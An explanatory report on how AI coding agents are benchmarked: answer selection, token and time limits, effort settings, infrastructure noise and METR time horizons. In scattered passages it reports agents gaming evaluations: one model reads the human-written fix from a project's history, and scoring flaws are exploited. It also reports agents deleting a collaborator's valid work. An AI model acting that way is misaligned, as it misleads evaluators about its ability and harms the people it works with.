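Raghavendra and colleagues' weaker selectors recovered between 31% and 41% of the gain on the Qwen3-Coder attempts. Choosing the patch most similar to the others, a form of majority voting for code, scored 47.6%. Running tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.0%, and asking GPT-5 whether a patch was correct scored 50.2%. Somewhat surprisingly, running purpose-written tests did no better than asking a model to read the patch. The researchers point out that such tests have to run properly and then separate good patches from bad ones.

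The choice of selector can change the same agent's score by several points. *SWE-Lego* (2026) applied three trained selectors to the same 16 attempts per task by a small coding model, and the resulting scores were 44.0%, 47.0% and 49.6%.

Adding candidates soon stops helping. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested two selectors on attempts by two models. Going from four candidates to eight raised one of the four scores by 1.4 points, left one unchanged and slightly lowered the other two. Extra candidates can lower the score of any selector that isn't perfect, because it may choose a new wrong answer over a correct one.

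A selector can lower the success rate when there is only one attempt to judge. In data that Iyengar analysed, a coding agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single run. Discarding the patches that a model judge rated more likely wrong than right reduced this to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and the agent had no second try. Some users would still want the filter, if a bad patch is worse for them than no patch.

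### Developers' scores with and without a selector

Developers can run several attempts, select one and report the result as their model's score. This is legitimate if they state how many attempts they ran and how they selected the answer, since a customer could do the same. It becomes misleading when readers compare the result with another model's single-run score.

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports single-run results separately from results that depend on selection. Its main results table gives averages over single runs, eight per task for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three for the SWE-bench tests. A separate section gives results for the Super model when it makes several attempts and then chooses among them by comparing them in pairs. That section also states the number of candidates, the judging criteria and the score without selection.

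Selecting among five attempts per task raised the Terminal-Bench score from 62.7% to 71.9%. Selecting among three attempts per task raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 71.5% to 79.8%, about 70% of the possible gain. But on SWE-bench Verified, three attempts and the same judging method added only 1.1 points. The gain depends on the benchmark, even with the same model and selector, so readers can't apply a standard discount to a selected score to recover the single-run score.

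The main table gives Nemotron 3.5 Super 60.7% on Terminal-Bench and a DeepSeek model 76.8%, a gap of 16 points. If NVIDIA had put Nemotron's selected score in that table, the gap would have looked like 5 points, although DeepSeek's score would still have come from single runs. The baseline in the selection experiment was 62.7%, so subtracting the main table's 60.7% from the selected score would overstate the selector's gain as 11 points instead of 9.

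Other developers have disclosed less. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) discusses earlier programming contest results, including OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It criticizes the developers of those closed systems for giving "little to no detail" of how they had used additional computing. A contest limits how many answers an entrant may submit, so choosing which ones to submit is part of the challenge, and a gold medal is a real achievement for the whole system. But without knowing the number of attempts and the method of selection, outsiders can't estimate what one attempt by the model would have scored.

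### Passing the tests and being usable

In the SWE-bench results above, a patch counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared that standard with human review of the same work.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' code. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing patch, while the projects' own programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on these tasks. So a patch that wasn't ready to merge could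 still save time. The sample is tiny, and METR describes the repair times as very rough.

A larger study by METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so human review is an imperfect check too.

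METR allowed for this by treating 68% as full marks. Even so, the agents scored about 24 points lower under human review than on the automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were rejected for style or for not meeting project standards. Others broke different code or didn't fix the problem, which the tests had missed. The tests appeared to reject valid patches only rarely. In an additional sample of 27 issues, the maintainers found one such case.

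One reason for the gap may be how developers train models. A METR researcher points out that any task with an automatic check can also be used for training, and that developers train extensively on such tasks. Benchmarks with automatic scoring are therefore likely to test the kind of work that AI systems have been trained on most.

The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study's figures may not hold for current agents. METR also stresses that the gap does not necessarily reflect a limit on what the agents could do, since better instructions might remove many of the faults. The agents could submit only once and got no comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. A maintainer who sends a patch back with an explanation gives the agent information for its next attempt that independent retries would not provide, however many there were.

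## Time and token limits

Many runs end before the agent submits anything for a reviewer to comment on, because the testers stop them at a limit on time, steps or tokens. These runs normally count as failures, just as wrong answers do. A low score may therefore mean that the agent can't do the tasks, or only that it was still working on them when it reached the limit.

Agents use up tokens quickly because the model rereads the conversation at every step. If a conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over 100 steps, the model reads about five million tokens in total. Long tasks take more steps, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 coding and hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives rough figures of thousands of tokens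 for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week, although individual tasks vary a lot.

### Success as a curve

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Four attempts reach the right answer, after 0.3, 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth never does. With a limit of one million tokens per attempt, the agent scores 40%. With five million it scores 60%, and with ten million 80%. Plotting the score against the limit gives what AISI calls a capability curve. Testers need only one set of attempts at the largest limit, because they can work out the scores at smaller limits from the same records.

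If the curve is still rising at the largest limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. In the example, going from five to ten million tokens added 20 points, and the fifth run might have succeeded after twelve million. A long flat stretch is better evidence that the agent can't do better, at least with that scaffold.

*SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests coding agents on projects that change while they work, found that scores levelled off while still low. Each doubling of the token limit up to four million added between 0.8 and 2.7 points for the five systems tested. Raising the limit from four million to sixteen million added less than 0.3 points in total, leaving scores at 7% to 12%. The agents had plenty of tokens left. Their mistakes included deleting a collaborator's valid work and relying on outdated information.

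### Five benchmarks with much larger limits

The most thorough study of these curves is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They used five benchmarks to test six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They also included older AISI data on hacking tasks, where scores mostly kept rising at even larger limits.

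Two of the five benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, test software work. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains hard questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, a model responds to medical conversations and a second model marks the responses against a checklist that doctors wrote.

Token limits ranged from 5 to 30 million per run, and an agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. Each agent made five runs per task in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the scaffold returned the same message after every submission, confirming that the answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, the scaffold showed the agent whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

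In long runs, when the conversation grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. It also ended a run when the agent submitted three or more answers in a row that a second model judged to be the same.

McFadyen and colleagues needed to know the usual limits to find out what the larger ones added. These were hard to establish because 69% of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit. The two software benchmarks normally limit minutes or steps, so the researchers worked out how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached those limits.

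| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
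| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where the usual limit is a range, the gains are measured from its upper end. The last column is calculated from the others and adjusts for the limits having grown by very different factors.

Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the limit rose by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, not far behind the gain on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small, noisy gain. Still, all six models were improving at ten million tokens, so their Terminal-Bench scores are lower bounds. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual limit.

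The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems, each worth about eight points, so the average gain equals between one and two problems. The problems are also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains across models was nearly as large as the average gain.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents used the extra tokens mostly to generate more answers. They had no tools on this benchmark, and the model could use at most 16,000 tokens for reasoning each time the scaffold called it, so a run of several million tokens was a long series of fairly short attempts at the same question.

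The benchmark itself may partly explain why SWE-Bench Pro's curve is flat. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and more tokens won't help an agent pass a test that rejects correct work. The agents in the AISI study solved 67% of their SWE-Bench Pro tasks on average, which may leave little room for improvement.

All the results come from one simple scaffold. Models might score higher with a better scaffold and the same number of tokens, so a flat curve in this study doesn't show that a benchmark is out of reach.

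### Why AISI's blog post reports a 25% gain

AISI's blog post about this research appears to contradict the paper. According to the post, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but the paper's gains on these benchmarks are 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Most of the difference between the paper and the blog post comes from where they start counting. The paper starts at 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, which are the highest limits in common use. By then the agents had made most of their progress. The blog post starts at one million, near the low end of the usual range for Terminal-Bench.

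The 25% is also probably a relative increase. For Humanity's Last Exam, the post reports a gain of about 22% from one million to five million tokens, while the paper reports 11.9 points from 64,000 to five million. The paper's range includes the post's, and scores on these curves never fall as the token limit rises, so the 22% can't be percentage points on the same data. If the 25% for software is relative too, it amounts to about 13 points on Terminal-Bench, where agents averaged 66% at ten million tokens.

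Both accounts can therefore be true. A tester misses little of what a model can do by using the most generous customary limits on software tasks, but misses a lot by stopping at a million tokens.

### Several answers in one run

An agent that submits a second answer within a run still has its first one in memory, unlike an agent starting a fresh retry. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose between the first submission and the best result after any number of submissions.

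| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing resubmission added 14 points, while tokens beyond the usual limit added almost nothing. Agents got 90% of the resubmission gain within the first three or four submissions, well before they approached 16 million tokens. Published SWE-Bench Pro scores are normally based on one submission, where the number is reported, so the submission limit lowers scores more than the token limit does.

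Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success on two benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The effect was far larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where the feedback is also least realistic. A programmer can often run tests and pass on the result, but someone who asks a model a hard academic question usually doesn't have the answer, so they can't tell the model to keep trying until it is right. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent with feedback could have gone through the options.

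The gains without feedback also overstate what a user would get, because the researchers credited the agent with its best answer even though it was not told which one was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents tended to keep a correct patch once they had written it. A small pilot suggested that using a model to select the answer could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

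Crediting the best submission also means that AISI's curves can never fall. Once a run has produced a correct answer, it counts as a success at every larger limit, even if the agent later abandons that answer. The curves therefore cannot show cases where extra tokens make the result worse.

### What newer models do with the extra tokens

Newer models scored higher at the largest limit on every benchmark except HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs, rather than one, solved it. Reliability was the share of runs that succeeded on tasks within reach, and efficiency was the number of output tokens a successful run needed.

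Reach improved on all five benchmarks. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and 63 on the small FrontierMath set, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, with gains of 15 points on Terminal-Bench and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro.

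Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a Terminal-Bench task, a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro and half as many on HealthBench. Token use showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models can do harder tasks, which often take more tokens, so a limit that was generous for an old model can restrict a new one. Under the same limit, the two models may then look closer in ability than they are. In AISI's hacking data, the choice of limit also affects the estimated speed of progress.

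### One long run or ten short ones

Testers can spend a token budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it. They reported pass@10 for the ten short runs.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Budget at which ten short runs overtake one long run |
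|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Fresh starts help most on questions that a model can answer in one go. On the other three benchmarks, the agent has to explore files, run programs and build on what it finds, and a run that is too short ends before this work produces a result. On Terminal-Bench, for example, one run of two million tokens does better than ten runs of 200,000.

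HealthBench's 28-point gain is probably inflated because the model that marks the answers is inconsistent. The differences between its marks and the consensus of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The paper argues that these errors cancel because the marks are too high about as often as they are too low. They would cancel in an average, but they raise pass@10 because only one of the ten marks has to be above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so that gain looks sound.

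The pass@10 column assumes a perfect selector. A real selector starts from a lower base here because each short run is less likely to succeed than a long one. If a Terminal-Bench run of one million tokens succeeds about 53% of the time, as AISI's blog post seems to imply, a selector would have to recover about two-thirds of the possible gain to match one long run. Most of the coding-agent selectors described earlier recovered less than that.

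On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several runs, although with six models the trend is only suggestive. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, even when the best of the ten was always chosen. Opus 4.6 also did worse with short runs on Terminal-Bench. Newer models seem better at noticing a dead end and changing course within a run, so starting over helps them less.

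*SEAR* (2026) compares one long session with the best of three sessions a third as long, using agents that write and improve programs that control robots. Its rule is that the long session does better when a model's first success usually comes later than a short session would end. On one set of tasks with a two-hour budget, some models had typically not succeeded within 40 minutes, and splitting the budget lowered their scores by between 5 and 24 points.

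In very long runs, the accumulated conversation can start to hinder an agent. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues on coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than repeated fresh attempts would have, but eventually fell behind them.

In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues gave a team of agents a billion tokens to speed up a program for graphics chips. The agents made their last improvement after 231 million tokens. From then on, they kept declaring their solution optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had already decided to stop.

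Their own system is a compromise between serial and parallel spending. Every session starts with an empty conversation, but the program around the agents passes on the best code so far and the results of earlier experiments. On each of four large software tasks, it was behind the best competitor after 175 million tokens and ahead after 700 million. Each comparison used only one run per method, but the results suggest that even a test with a 175-million-token limit can produce the wrong ranking.

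### When more effort lowers the score

Raising a token limit doesn't change what an agent does before it reaches the old limit. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason and can change their behaviour from the first step. Higher effort can therefore lower a score, which a higher token limit can't do in AISI's curves.

In the 2025 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong, because the 21 include ties. The models date from 2025, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, a quarter of what AISI allowed per model call.

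Newer models usually score higher on average at higher effort settings. Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models at several settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). On Terminal-Bench, the small model GPT-5.6-luna rose from 49% at low effort to 71% at the highest setting tested. The larger GPT-5.6-sol did best at the second-highest setting, where it solved 76 of 89 tasks. At the highest setting, it solved five tasks it had failed before but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell to 73.

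That fall is weak evidence of harm, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. If 13 tasks changed outcome purely by luck, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues used four runs per task on another benchmark and found that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

Their experiments on SWE-Bench Pro also raise doubts about the gains from extra effort. The original version of the benchmark includes each project's history, where an agent can find the human programmer's fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked at that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting, while its score rose from 61% to 77%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59% at both settings. Much of the apparent benefit of extra effort therefore seems to have come from looking up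 the answer, although a sample of only 44 tasks could have missed a modest real gain.

Higher effort more clearly harmed one model in *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests computer-use agents while other agents interfere and allows 20 steps. It helped five of the ten models and made no significant difference to four, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its steps. It hit the limit in 92% of its failed attempts. Some of these might have succeeded with more steps, so the result partly reflects the limit.

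In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Some of the tasks test whether an agent notices a problem in a shared workspace that nobody has asked it to fix. At high effort, Kimi wrote 26% more text on these tasks but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89. It concentrated on its assignment, read less of the workspace, and passed 27% of the runs instead of 52%.

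Longer reasoning can also make the answer to a single question worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that leads a model away from a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked these switches away from correct answers and found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones.

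Extra effort hurts some models on some tasks, but it helps current models more often than it hurts them. On *CoworkerBench*, the simulated workplace, the models whose reasoning increased most at higher effort also improved most.

A model can reserve high effort for the tasks that need it if there is a reliable way to check its work. Sun and colleagues had models start at the lowest effort and try again at the highest only if the first attempt failed. GPT-5.6-sol scored 89% on Terminal-Bench this way, compared with 83% when it used the highest effort throughout. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the method allows two attempts instead of one and uses the benchmark's own tests to decide whether to retry.

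### Limits set by the clock and the computer

A token limit gives every agent the same allowance however fast its model runs, but under a clock limit an agent on a slow server gets through fewer steps. Terminal-Bench allows between ten minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. Sun and colleagues had to multiply the time limits by three for two of the models they rented from a hosting company, by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for a DeepSeek model. Under the standard limits, these models' scores would have depended heavily on the speed of the host.

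Clock limits also favour systems that use many agents at once because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a team of agents can use far more computing in an hour than a single agent. A clock limit makes sense when the real job has a deadline, but the result then describes a model running on a particular service. Even AISI's estimate of Terminal-Bench's usual token limit depends on how fast the models ran during the study, because the researchers converted it from minutes.

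Memory limits can end a run too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the public leaderboard. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any run that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

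Anthropic ran the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit. The share of runs that failed because of the computing setup fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by six points.

As resources increased to about three times the recommended amount, fewer runs crashed but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the crashes declined, because the agents had begun to solve tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-analysis software. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under tight or generous limits.

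The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads below three points unless the testers used matching setups. The uncertainty from differing setups comes on top of the ordinary variation between runs.

Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many customers are using it, but they haven't measured this effect. A company can set aside servers to test its own model, but outside testers usually have to share servers with other customers.

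## Task length and the required success rate

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, whereas limits on time and tokens apply to the agent. Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so a quoted horizon is incomplete without its success rate. An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, and in principle the agent has a horizon for every other success rate.

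### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and report that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's figure instead.

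METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They also check that the agent had enough tokens, because the token budget can affect the measured time horizon.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR's curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is

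S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to read as odds, since the odds of success are (h/t)^b. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 1. On two-hour tasks, its odds are even. On 30-minute tasks, which are a quarter as long, the odds are four to one, or 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. METR chooses h and b separately for each model so that the curve matches the results of all its runs as closely as possible.

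*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore reduced the task length by a factor of more than five.

A 50% success rate at the horizon can average over tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it never solves. METR looked at the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the range around GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, another third never, and the rest some of the time. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task, six runs would have all had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

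Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models and all task lengths. If success rates had depended only on task length, a model's runs on a task would all have succeeded or all have failed in about 60% of model-task pairs, but this happened in 83%. Much of an agent's failure rate at a given length therefore comes from particular tasks that it nearly always fails.

### What a horizon does not mean

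The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time an agent can work alone, as people often assume. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent could also spend a whole day on a task that takes a person an hour, and that would not make its horizon any longer.

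Adding up small jobs does not lengthen a time horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its longer tasks are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

METR suggests imagining the person in the comparison as a recent hire or a freelance contractor who is new to the project, since its tasks come with full instructions and require no knowledge of a company's code or customers. An employee who knows the code could do many of these tasks faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

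The figures are mostly for software work. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. On some sets of tasks, length isn't a good guide to difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

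### Current horizons and their doubling time

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

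A doubling every 3.6 months amounts to a tenfold increase in a year. It is a little faster than the doubling every four months that METR's plot showed before the update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and about twice as fast as the doubling every seven months that METR estimated for 2019 to early 2025. The tenfold increase is believable given METR's earlier figures. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, and ten times that is about 49 hours.

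The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks because the set had too few long ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

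The November update includes tasks far longer than the old ones, which should help separate the leading models. But Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimated rather than measured.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, examined how much errors in the human times matter. METR leaves out the times of people who failed a task, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Taking those failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.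 If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the rate of growth stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. If METR's experts overestimate the time needed for long tasks more than for short ones, the newest models' horizons will be too long and progress will look faster than it is, while underestimating long tasks will make it look slower. This matters more now that the trend depends on week-long tasks whose times are estimated.

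METR also added tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas all models were clearly below it a year ago. A time horizon of a working week on checkable software tasks does not imply the same horizon on this kind of work.

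### Converting a 50% horizon into a stricter one

Few people would hand over a job to an agent that fails half the time. Estimating how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time requires knowing how quickly its failure rate falls as tasks get shorter.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest possible answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, with the minutes again measured in human time. Success then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays with time:

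S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is the 50% horizon, and Ord calls it the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model would hold if a task were a long chain of steps, any of which could ruin the attempt, and if agents seldom recovered from their mistakes. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, because the chance of completing three stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, so its 80% horizon was about a quarter as long. Ord judged, without a formal test, that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead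 of two.

On METR's log-logistic curve, the horizon for a required success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b), where h is the 50% horizon. At 99%, this is h × 99^(−1/b). The table compares the two kinds of curve, with two values of b. Each cell gives the horizon at the stricter success rate as a fraction of the 50% horizon and, in brackets, its length when the 50% horizon is 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Log-logistic, b = 1 | Log-logistic, b = 0.6 |
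|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 (13 hours) | 1/4 (10 hours) | 1/10 (4 hours) |
| 90% | 1/7 (6 hours) | 1/9 (4.4 hours) | 1/39 (1 hour) |
| 99% | 1/70 (35 minutes) | 1/99 (24 minutes) | 1/2,100 (68 seconds) |
| 99.9% | 1/700 (3.5 minutes) | 1/999 (2.4 minutes) | 1/100,000 (1.4 seconds) |

(Ord's paper prints 1/70 for 99.9% as well as for 99%, but his formula gives about 1/700.)

All three curves are constructed to agree at 50%. At 80% the longest horizon is about three times the shortest, a difference that would be hard to notice in data as noisy as METR's. At 99% it is 30 times the shortest, and at 99.9% more than 140 times. A 99% horizon derived from a 50% one therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

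Even if we accept METR's curve, the estimate of GPT-5's 99% horizon depends heavily on b. The two horizons that METR published for GPT-5 in 2025 imply a b of about 0.8, which puts the 99% horizon at roughly 30 seconds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curve to METR's older set of tasks and got a b of 1.11. With the same 50% horizon, that puts the 99% horizon at a little over two minutes. METR has since corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a statistical adjustment that usually flattens fitted curves, which may explain part of the difference.

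### Whether agents fail faster or slower as they go

Later analyses fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a generalisation of exponential decay in which the failure rate can rise or fall as the task goes on. A shape value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower value means it appears to fall. According to Zhao, Fergus Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rates decline as a task goes on.

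If he is right, an agent that has worked on a task for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than one that is just starting, and agents are more likely to complete long tasks than the constant-rate model implies. Ruiqi Zhao, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, objects that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

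Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. Someone who sees only these averages and assumes that all tasks are alike will calculate that the agent has a 27% chance of failing in the first hour, 20% in the second, and about 6% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The failure rate seems to fall because the agent's successes on long tasks are nearly all on easy ones.

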